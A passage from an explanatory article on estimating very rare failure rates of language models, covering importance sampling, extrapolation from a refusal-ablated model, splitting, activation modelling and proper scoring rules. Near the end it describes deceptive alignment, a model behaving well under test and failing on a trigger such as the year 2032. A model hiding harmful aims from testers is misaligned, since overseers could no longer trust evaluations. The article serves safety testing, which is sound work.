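Accuracy at the lowest rates is also hard to check. A request that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 produces one failure on average in the 10,000 reference samples, and the 95% interval around a single failure runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests with no failures in the reference samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The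 comparison is therefore more convincing for failure rates around 1 in 1,000 than for the lowest rates.

### Training a proposal model

Steering needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the search for settings can't make progress until some samples fail. Yang and colleagues avoid both requirements by training the proposal model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adds a small set of parameters to the original model and trains them to raise a substitute score, which changes gradually even while no response fails. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities limits the side effects. The program strengthens this penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even.

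The substitute score doesn't have to match the failure exactly. In one of their examples, an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. A score that rewards any delete command would work, because it covers every case of the failure. Some samples would be wasted on harmless delete commands, but the judge would give those zero. A score that missed one way of deleting data would be much worse, because training could make that method rarer.

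To check the method at very low probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most of the tests, the "failure" was that GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2 used a particular token $v$ somewhere in its next 10 to 50 tokens. The probability of this event is the average, over ordinary responses $y$ of length $L$, of

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})\;\mathbf{1}[\,v \text{ has not yet appeared}\,]$$

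Every response contributes to this average even if the token never appears, so a moderate number of samples is enough to measure a probability of one in a billion to within about 1%. This shortcut would make importance sampling unnecessary for single tokens, but no similar shortcut exists for most harmful behaviour.

For ten tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, sampling from the trained proposal models for GPT-2 took about 1,100 responses of 50 tokens to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Naive sampling took about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 responses for each event. Even with training included, the method reduced computation about 950-fold.

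For more common events, training can take more computation than it saves. The table shows the results when GPT-2 had to write three given words in order, but not necessarily side by side, within ten tokens.

| Words | Probability | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 12-fold | none (59 times as much) |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 113-fold | none (2.4 times as much) |
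| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

The estimate must again be within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs. Naive sampling needs about $3/p$ responses to meet this target, which is just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who wanted a more precise estimate would draw more samples from the same trained model, so training would be a smaller share of the total work.

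Allowing the three words to appear in any order made the task harder, because the proposal model had to cover six orders instead of one. The words "the", "was" and "connect" in any order have a probability of about 1 in 270,000, and estimating it took 4,096 responses from the proposal model. For "the", "was" and "village" in that order, which is only slightly more common, it took 512. A harmful answer can take many more than six forms, so the large reduction in sampling for single tokens is probably a poor guide to the reduction testers would get for harmful behaviour.

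### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, published in 2026, also uses an altered model but does without importance weights. It measures the failure rate on a series of blends between the altered model and the original, then extends the trend to the original. The name comes from "logit", another word for the raw score that a model gives each token. At every step, the blend combines the scores of the two models:

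$$u_\alpha = \alpha\,u_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{altered}}$$

The text comes from the altered model alone at $\alpha = 0$ and from the original alone at $\alpha = 1$. In tests, the original was Qwen 3 4B and the altered model was a version with its refusal direction removed. Once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rose.

The procedure starts near the original model, at $\alpha = 0.95$, and moves towards the altered model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until at least half of them fail. It then moves back towards the original with 13 to 100 responses per step and stops when none fail. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the measured failure rates predicts the rate for the original model, at $\alpha = 1$.

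For example, suppose the failure rate is 40% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 4% at $\alpha = 0.7$. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.1, so the line predicts 4 in 100,000 for the original model. But 100 responses at $\alpha = 0.7$ could easily include only two failures, and the line would then predict 2.5 in a million, which is 16 times lower. Measuring more blends makes the prediction less sensitive to such errors, but the effect of any error in the slope still grows with the distance to $\alpha = 1$.

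The method's developers tested it on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They kept the prompts on which Qwen 3 4B had not complied in 100 responses and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. The method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses.

That saving applies to ranking prompts. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the failing group gets a higher predicted rate than one from the other group. If every prediction were 100 times too high, the score would be the same. A tester could reasonably use the method to choose prompts for a larger test, but this result doesn't show that a predicted rate of 1 in 50,000 is close to the true rate.

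In the same test, Logit Path Extrapolation did better than importance sampling. However, the proposal model was the version without the refusal direction, with no mixing, switching or search for good settings, so the comparison doesn't show that extrapolation would beat importance sampling with a well-tuned proposal model. The straight line was also observed in only one pair of models, and it may not continue into the range where no failures have appeared.

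### Failures that the altered model does not share

All of these methods use another model's failures to draw conclusions about the original model. If the two models fail in different ways, the estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model insults its users. The original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, so its failure probability is 1.1 in 100,000. The altered model says "numbskull" in half of its responses but "buffoon" only once in a million.

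With 500 samples from the altered model, the tester sees about 250 numbskulls, each with a weight of 0.000002, and almost certainly no buffoons. The estimate is one in a million, which is 11 times too low because it leaves out "buffoon", the original model's most common insult. Yet the estimate seems very precise, with a standard error of only 4.5% of its value, because all the observed weights are equal.

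Importance sampling is still correct on average here, but only because rare, enormous overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so it doesn't help in practice. About one test in 2,000 would include a buffoon. That response would have a weight of 10, and the estimate would jump to about 2%, roughly 1,800 times the true rate.

Extrapolation has the same difficulty. As the tester blends in more of the altered model, "numbskull" becomes more common and "buffoon" does not. The extrapolated line therefore tracks the rate of "numbskull" and again gives an estimate of about one in a million.

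If half of the complete responses came from the original model, no weight could exceed 2, so the enormous overestimates would disappear, but the tester would still need hundreds of thousands of samples to see a buffoon. The steering method mixes in the original model token by token, which gives a much looser limit on the weights because the bounds for each token multiply together.

Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show that a proposal model covers all the failures. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how equal the weights are, and in the insult example it would be perfect among the failures. Their penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities does not solve this. It applies to every response sampled in training, including those that don't fail, but the proposal model writes all of these responses, so a kind of failure that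 it hardly ever writes can go undetected.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a small story-writing model. The model continued a children's story, and a continuation counted as a failure if its toxicity score was at least 5. Samples from a steered proposal model built for this threshold gave an estimated failure rate of 4.5 in 100,000, close to the 4.4 from about a million naive samples. Lowering the threshold to 3 raised the true rate to about 29 in 100,000, but the estimate from the same proposal samples rose only to 12. The proposal model had concentrated on extremely toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures.

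Very low estimates need particular caution for this reason. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives Phi-4 a failure probability of 5 in a trillion for one request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The failure may be that rare, or the steered model may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would hardly ever write and missed the one Phi-4 is most likely to write. Even one failure in 10,000 ordinary samples from Phi-4 would be overwhelming evidence against the estimate, though finding none could not confirm it. Another useful check would be to build a second proposal model in a different way and compare the failures that the two models produce.

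### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods make rare failures easier to reach without replacing the original model. They break the path to a failure into stages, each of which is fairly likely once the previous one has happened. If $S_1, \dots, S_K$ are the stages and $S_K$ is the failure itself, then

$$p(x) = P(S_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(S_k \mid S_{k-1})$$

Suppose a failure with a probability of one in a million has six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the tester draws 1,000 independent samples at each stage, about 100 will succeed each time, and the product of the six estimated probabilities will have a relative error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples, while naive sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*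 (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) use the same formula for cases where the prompt is the rare part.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to responses as the model writes them, using a weighted ensemble, a method first developed to simulate proteins. The tester starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them after a few tokens. Suppose 990 seem to be heading for a refusal and 10 for compliance. The tester cuts the first group to 500 responses, which share the group's total weight of 0.99, so each has a weight of 0.00198. The tester then copies the other ten until there are 500, which share a weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. The original model continues all 1,000, with more pauses along the way. If 100 of the copies end in failure and none of the other responses do, the estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.00002 = 0.002$.

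The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, because each group keeps its total weight. Poorly chosen groups only make it less precise. But the 500 copies all come from ten responses, so the tester has measured the first stage with only ten successes. If no response had seemed to be heading towards the failure before the first pause, the tester would have had nothing to copy. The method therefore works best when responses approach a failure gradually and the tester can recognise this early.

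A toxicity score gives little information about the first few words of a story, so Liu and colleagues group the early text by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later. They tested several versions on a story prompt with a failure probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, using 14,336 samples per run. They also tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a guide to steer partial responses towards the target. The last row of the table and the savings for the first two methods are derived from the paper's other figures.

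| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Runs that estimated zero | Saving in samples over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal model | 1.67 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
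| Naive sampling | 1.24 | 84% | 1 |

A saving below 1 means the method needs more samples than naive sampling for the same average squared error. Only one version in the table did better than naive sampling, by a factor of about two, and another, which also began with activations, only matched it. Yet nearly every run of the better methods found some failures, while a naive test of the same size would usually find none. The savings are small despite this because a few very high estimates dominate the squared error. A tester who mainly wants examples of a failure, or a rough idea of its rate, may gain more from these methods than the last column suggests.

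The average estimates do not show which method is most accurate. The reference value of 1.24 is based on only about 13 failures in about a million naive samples, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1. Every estimate in the table falls inside that range except the one from random groups, which is just above it.

Liu and colleagues also ran the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. On a disinformation request with a failure probability of 2.6%, the weighted ensemble estimated 2.2% and the steered proposal model 1.8%. Failures this common don't need a special method, because naive sampling would have produced about 27 per run, with about the same spread between runs as the weighted ensemble. The steered model failed in 2.3% of its responses, slightly less often than the original. Since steering had not made failures more common, this result is weak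 evidence against a well-chosen proposal model.

The weighted ensemble had a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changed. After the toxicity threshold fell from 5 to 3, its estimates were within 1% to 14% of the reference, depending on how it grouped the responses. The original model had written all the text, so milder failures still appeared in reasonable proportions. An organisation that expects to revise its definition of harm could therefore reuse old samples more safely.

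### Editing responses towards the tail

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also use a chain of increasingly rare outputs, but they work with complete responses. They give each response a score $s(y)$ and define a series of distorted distributions,

$$P_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the distribution is that of the original model, and a larger $\lambda$ favours higher scores. To sample from a distorted distribution, the program takes an existing response, cuts it at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher scores. After many edits, it increases $\lambda$ and repeats the process. A final calculation combines the samples from all values of $\lambda$ and removes the distortion.

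The method was tested on an 8-million-parameter model trained to write simple children's stories. The goal was to find stories that were very hard to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The method and naive sampling each generated about 400 million tokens. The edited samples reached readability scores that naive sampling never produced, and gave estimates for outcomes orders of magnitude rarer. Many of the most extreme stories were hard to read because they repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu".

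The estimates for the rarest scores were still unstable. Doubling the number of edits changed some of them by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues consider the estimates reliable only to the order of magnitude. Each new response shares its opening with the one before, and a long series of edits can stay near one kind of failure without reaching another. Yang and colleagues compared the method with their own on single-token events. It gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but found no examples of tokens with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, even with 38% more computation than their own method, including training.

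The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a response approaches failure. Readability is already such a score, but a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide one, because nearly every edit to a clean response would produce another clean response. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute for such a judge. This raises the same concern as the substitute scores for training, because any kind of failure that the substitute doesn't detect will remain rare in the samples.

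### Who can use these methods?

Steering and training both require the model's weights, and Logit Path Extrapolation requires the full set of token scores from two related models at every step. Anyone can meet these conditions with an open-weight model. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can, and the developer may already have a version with less safety training to use as the altered model.

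Liu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run a weighted ensemble on a commercial model if they formed the groups from the judge's score alone. Dorman and colleagues say that their method needs only completions and could work through standard APIs. But both methods require the model to continue a partial response it wrote earlier, so the API limits on forced openings apply to them too.

This method is difficult to apply to reasoning models, even for their developers. The importance weight has to include every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, because the steering changes both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the formula for this case but reports no test of it. With thousands of reasoning tokens, even small differences between the original and steered models could make the weights too unequal to be useful. Switching back to the original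 model after the first few tokens would limit the problem, but such early steering may have little effect on the answer after a long chain of reasoning.

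## How can failures be estimated when the rare thing is the input?

Steering, splitting and tree search start from a prompt the tester has chosen. They are little help with model B, the hypothetical model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, because the tester doesn't know which prompt to start from.

Wu and Hilton studied a pure form of this problem. Their models use greedy decoding and produce a single token, so each prompt's failure probability is either 0 or 1. The tester picks a target token $t$ to stand for the failure. If $M(x)$ is the model's most probable token after prompt $x$, the quantity to estimate is

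$$\mu = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) = t\,]$$

Greedy decoding makes this hard. If the model sampled its answer, it would give $t$ some probability after every prompt, and the tester could average those probabilities over a moderate number of prompts, much like the shortcut that Yang and colleagues used for single tokens. Under greedy decoding, nearly every prompt contributes exactly zero to the average, so an ordinary sample will usually contain only zeros.

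### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions in which each token is chosen independently at random. One distribution consists of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Others consist of hexadecimal characters, random English words, or pieces of Python code ending in a colon.

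For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, except that the hexadecimal prompts had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one. They computed the true probabilities from the $2^{32}$ prompts per distribution mentioned earlier. Each estimation method could use about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls. With that many calls, naive sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token with probability $10^{-5}$ at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance for a token with probability $10^{-9}$.

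### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Importance sampling works on prompts as it does on responses. The tester draws prompts from a proposal distribution $Q$ that makes the target token more likely, and weights each success by $D(x)/Q(x)$. Wu and Hilton built $Q$ in two ways.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the prompt separately. If $D_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the new probability is

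$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where $s_i(v)$ estimates how much the target's raw score would rise if position $i$ held $v$, and $T$ controls how strongly the proposal favours such tokens. The estimate comes from gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. The program averages them over prompts drawn from $Q$ itself, so it has to keep updating $Q$ and the scores together.

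ITGIS misses combinations of tokens. Suppose a model outputs the target only when the last two characters of a hexadecimal prompt match. There are 16 matching pairs out of 256, so the true rate is 1 in 16. ITGIS can favour particular characters in each position, but not matching pairs. If it settles on "a" in both positions, every sampled prompt produces the target, but each has a weight of 1/256, so the estimate is a sixteenth of the true rate.

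Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead:

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{u_t(x)/T}$$

Here $u_t(x)$ is the target's raw score after prompt $x$. The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to $Q(x)$.

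Both methods use gradients, so they require the model's weights. They also require the exact probability of each prompt under $D$, which nobody knows for real user traffic. If the search never finds a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation doesn't require a search for the rare inputs. The tester runs the model on ordinary prompts, records some of its activations, and fits a probability distribution to them. The tester then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target, which works even if none of the recorded prompts fall in that region.

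The simplest version in the benchmark, Gaussian Logit Difference, treats the gap between the target's raw score and the highest raw score as roughly normally distributed. Suppose the target trails by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. For the target to have the highest score, the gap has to be six standard deviations smaller than average, which has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. This estimate is fragile, because a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2 would make it 25 times higher. The true distribution may also differ from a normal curve in the tail, where the tester has no observations.

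Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about shape. It uses the last vector of activations, from which the model computes the scores of all tokens, and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the vector for $n$ random prompts.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling and rotating them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
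4. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$ and report the share of combinations for which the target wins:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\}\Big|$$

$S$ is the set of vectors for which the target has the highest score. With $n = 65{,}536$ recorded vectors, there are $2^{32}$ combinations, as many as the prompts used to compute the true rates. The program sorts the values of $a$ and works out, for each $b$, which range of $a$ would give the target the highest score, so it doesn't have to test the combinations one by one.

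For example, suppose the target wins only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large, and each is that large in 1 prompt in 10,000. About six or seven recorded vectors will have a large $a$ and about as many a large $b$, but probably none will have both. QLD pairs the large values of $a$ with the large values of $b$ and estimates the target's probability at about $10^{-8}$.

That figure is right only if $a$ and $b$ are independent. If the same odd prompts make both large, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 10,000. If a large $a$ rules out a large $b$, the true probability is zero.

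Whitening makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Let $a$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $b$ be 0 when $a$ is 0 and 1 otherwise. The two are uncorrelated, because $b$ is the same for positive and negative $a$. But $a = 1$ never occurs with $b = 0$, while the independence assumption gives that combination a probability of 1/9. More samples don't remove this kind of error, and Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levelled off as they added samples.

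### How should a tester score such estimates?

Squared error, the usual measure, is nearly useless at these probabilities because it barely penalizes missing a rare token entirely. If the true rate is $10^{-9}$ and the estimate is zero, the squared error is $10^{-18}$. If the true rate is $10^{-5}$ and the estimate is only 10% too high, the squared error is $10^{-12}$, a million times larger.

Squaring the error in the logarithm penalizes an error by a given factor equally at every scale, but it favors an answer that is too low when the tester is uncertain. Suppose a tester thinks the rate is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected rate, which determines the expected number of failures, is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The log-squared error is smallest, on average, for an answer of $10^{-7}$, which is 50 times lower. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the expected rate gives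 the best expected score.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which is proper and depends only on the ratio of the true rate $q$ to the estimate $\hat q$:

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. This was a serious problem because the search methods often returned zero.

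To solve this, they replaced each estimate $z$ with $az^c + b$, with the constants fitted to the true rates of the other tokens in the same distribution. A zero then becomes $b$. But the fit also corrects systematic errors. If a method's estimates were all 100 times too high, setting $a = 0.01$ would make its score perfect. The scores below therefore measure how well the true rate can be predicted from a method's output, and a method with a good score may still give raw estimates that are far off.

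| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Best constant guess | 2.5 to 2.6 | 2.5 to 2.6 |

Lower values are better. The methods that search for prompts beat activation extrapolation on both models, with ITGIS ahead on the smaller model and MHIS ahead on the larger. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that MHIS leads on the larger model because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. The simple Gaussian method did barely better than a constant estimate.

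None of these scores is very good. A method would get a loss of 1.37 if all its estimates were about ten times too high, or if they were all about 3.7 times too low. The best constant guess scores the same as a method whose estimates are all about 34 times too high.

### Scoring without the fit

A tester with a real model can't use this fit, because it requires the true rates that the tester is trying to estimate. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that handles zeros directly, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For one token it is

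$$B(q \mid \hat q) = \int_{q}^{\hat q} (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

where $t$ is just the variable of integration. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. To put all scales on the same footing, they multiply the result by $q^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging over tokens, and a further factor of $q^{-\gamma}$ can give extra weight to the rarest ones.

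The table gives the loss for a tenfold error, with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ set to zero.

| $\alpha$ | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared relative error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura-Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the two errors have the same loss. For an audit of catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, Parulekar and Liu suggest values of $\alpha$ from 3 to 6.

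### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimation method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Like the splitting methods described earlier, it reaches a rare event through a series of less rare stages, but its stages are regions of activation space.

The program starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary prompts. It scores each one by the target token's margin, which is the target's raw score minus the highest score of any other token. It keeps the 40% with the highest margins, using the cutoff as the threshold for that round, and copies them at random until there are 2,000 again. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps, and the program rejects any step that would take the margin below the threshold. The program repeats this until the threshold reaches zero, where the target has the highest score, and multiplies the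 survival rates from all the rounds to estimate the probability. With 40% surviving each time, a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds.

The random steps have to follow a distribution, or the vectors would drift to values that no prompt could produce. Parulekar and Liu assume that each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. The method therefore still depends on assuming independence, and now also on assuming the shape of the distribution.

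They ran all the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without the fit. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 1.5** | | | | |
| One layer | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| Two layers | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Four layers | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| **α = 2** | | | | |
| One layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
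| Two layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When both kinds of error count equally, GA-AMLS does best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates count more ($\alpha = 2$), QLD does best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly in this setting, while GA-AMLS occasionally gives an estimate thousands of times too low.

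The search methods beat QLD in the original comparison but now come last by a wide margin. Parulekar and Liu corrected a bug in the public QLD code, which explains some of the change, but the main reason is probably that the scoring no longer includes the fit, which used information a tester wouldn't have. The fit had turned the search methods' estimates of zero into reasonable guesses, and without it each zero gets a huge penalty.

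The size of that penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. At $\alpha = 1.5$ and the paper's $\varepsilon$ of $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 if the true rate is $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 if it is $10^{-5}$. For the rarest tokens, the penalty is so low that it favours underestimates. On tokens with rates between about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$, a program that always answered zero would have a loss between 33 and 69, while QLD's loss was between 95 and 139, depending on the model. GA-AMLS did better than both, with a loss of about 18.

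The "true" rates are least certain for the same tokens, with a relative standard error of 48% at a probability of $10^{-9}$. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens that appeared least often in the reference sample, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$. For the most common tokens in the benchmark, QLD was better on the two larger models.

### How much depends on the assumed tail?

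The near-tie on the two-layer model comes largely from the hexadecimal prompts, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273. Its average loss over the other seven distributions was 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

Parulekar and Liu traced the problem to the assumed distribution. They took 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal prompts and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. There was one with the standard settings and 11 with a normal distribution instead of the Student-t. There were none with an even heavier-tailed Student-t, or with a version in which the coordinates tended to be extreme together. On two other input distributions, the choice of assumed distribution made much less difference.

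A tester working on a real model would not have the true rates needed to check which tail was right. Tuning on more common tokens, as Parulekar and Liu did, helps only if the tail keeps the same shape further out. With heavy tails, there is also a risk that the vectors that produce the target do not correspond to any possible prompt.

GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the search methods, so part of its accuracy comes from using more computation.

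### Why look for methods that need no example?

The Alignment Research Center still prefers methods that look inside the model, although search did better in its own experiment. Its main argument is that some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen string. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of getting that string as zero, but we can easily get a better estimate, $2^{-256}$, by treating the output as random.

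The Center is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well as long as it appears to be under test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester may be unable to write a prompt that would convince such a model that the date has arrived. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the model would still sometimes mistake a test for a real situation, though perhaps extremely rarely. A benign model would have no such tendency, so even a rough estimate of the probability could distinguish the two.

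To show how a tester might estimate the probability of a failure without an example of one, the Center imagines a judge that labels an action catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 particular respects at once. If the tester could find the internal feature behind each respect, and each feature was active on 1% of prompts, the estimated probability would be $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. As with QLD, the estimate depends heavily on assuming independence. If the same prompts activated all 20 features, the true probability would be 1%.

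An estimate of this kind could also be useful in training. A developer can already search for prompts that cause failures and train the model on them. If the estimate comes from the model's weights and activations, the developer could adjust the weights to lower the estimate without seeing a failure.

The SHA-256 example also shows a limit of the approach. An input that gives the chosen string may be rare among random inputs, but someone who has one can use it whenever they like. Similarly, a model might fail only when it sees the solution to a certain puzzle. The failure could have a negligible probability over the tester's prompts and still occur the day someone publishes the solution. The Center acknowledges this problem and hopes to solve it by including in the estimate any information the model itself contains about its future inputs, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

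### Results on random networks

The Center describes a general approach called layer-by-layer activation modelling, which starts with a distribution over prompts and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. In the Center's example of how this can fail, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the prompt, and the second computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but an approximation that treats each one as a separate coin flip predicts a mismatch half the time. Accurate estimates are also computationally infeasible in the general case, so any practical method has to exploit something about how real models come about.

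The approach has worked well on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Its method tracks the mean of each layer's activations, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a normal curve, without running any inputs through the network.

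In one test, the rare event was an internal value exceeding 3, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 naive samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its relative error was below 30%. Naive sampling with the same computation would have a relative error of about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing zero. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

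This is the strongest evidence so far that a tester can estimate rare failures without examples, but the method's accuracy depends on the weights being random. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of random sampling on one model with only 432 parameters from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models.

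### From single tokens to real harms

The language-model results also concern single output tokens, which are very different from the failures that testers care about. A developer worried about one particular token could block it. A harmful plan or a piece of insecure code takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a judge has to read the whole response. Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem covers such failures because the event can be any property that a program can check, including another model's classification of the response. The estimate would then also include responses that the judge wrongly flags.

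The methods would also have to change. MHIS could in principle search for prompts that lead to a bad response, but it would need a score that rises as a prompt gets closer to causing one. QLD and GA-AMLS rely on a single activation vector determining the next token. In a long response, the model computes a new vector for every token, and each depends on the tokens before it, so no single last-layer vector determines whether the response will fail.

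The prompts were also unrealistic, because they were strings of independent random words. ITGIS needs that independence. QLD could run on real user prompts, because it needs only samples of them and not their probabilities. But nobody has shown that QLD or GA-AMLS would give accurate estimates on such prompts, or on any model with more than four layers.

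## Can a small test predict failures at deployment scale?

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a product that will receive millions a day. Even if the test prompts come from the same population as those users send, the worst of a million prompts will probably be worse than the worst of a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, offers a way to estimate how much worse.

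When a model samples its responses, prompts that have never failed can still have different failure probabilities. If a tester samples one response to each of a thousand prompts, the test will probably show no failures whether the highest failure probability among the prompts is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. The tester has more reason to worry in the first case.

The tester therefore estimates the failure probability of every test prompt, by repeated sampling or one of the methods described earlier that take less compute, and takes the ten highest. These ten values show how quickly the probability rises as prompts get rarer. Extending the trend gives a forecast for prompts too rare to have appeared in the test.

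### Extending the trend

Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest value is a rough estimate of $Q(1000)$ and the tenth highest of $Q(100)$. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the logarithm of $Q(n)$ by the same fraction.

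To find the constants, the tester converts each failure probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If the law holds, the share $S$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line,

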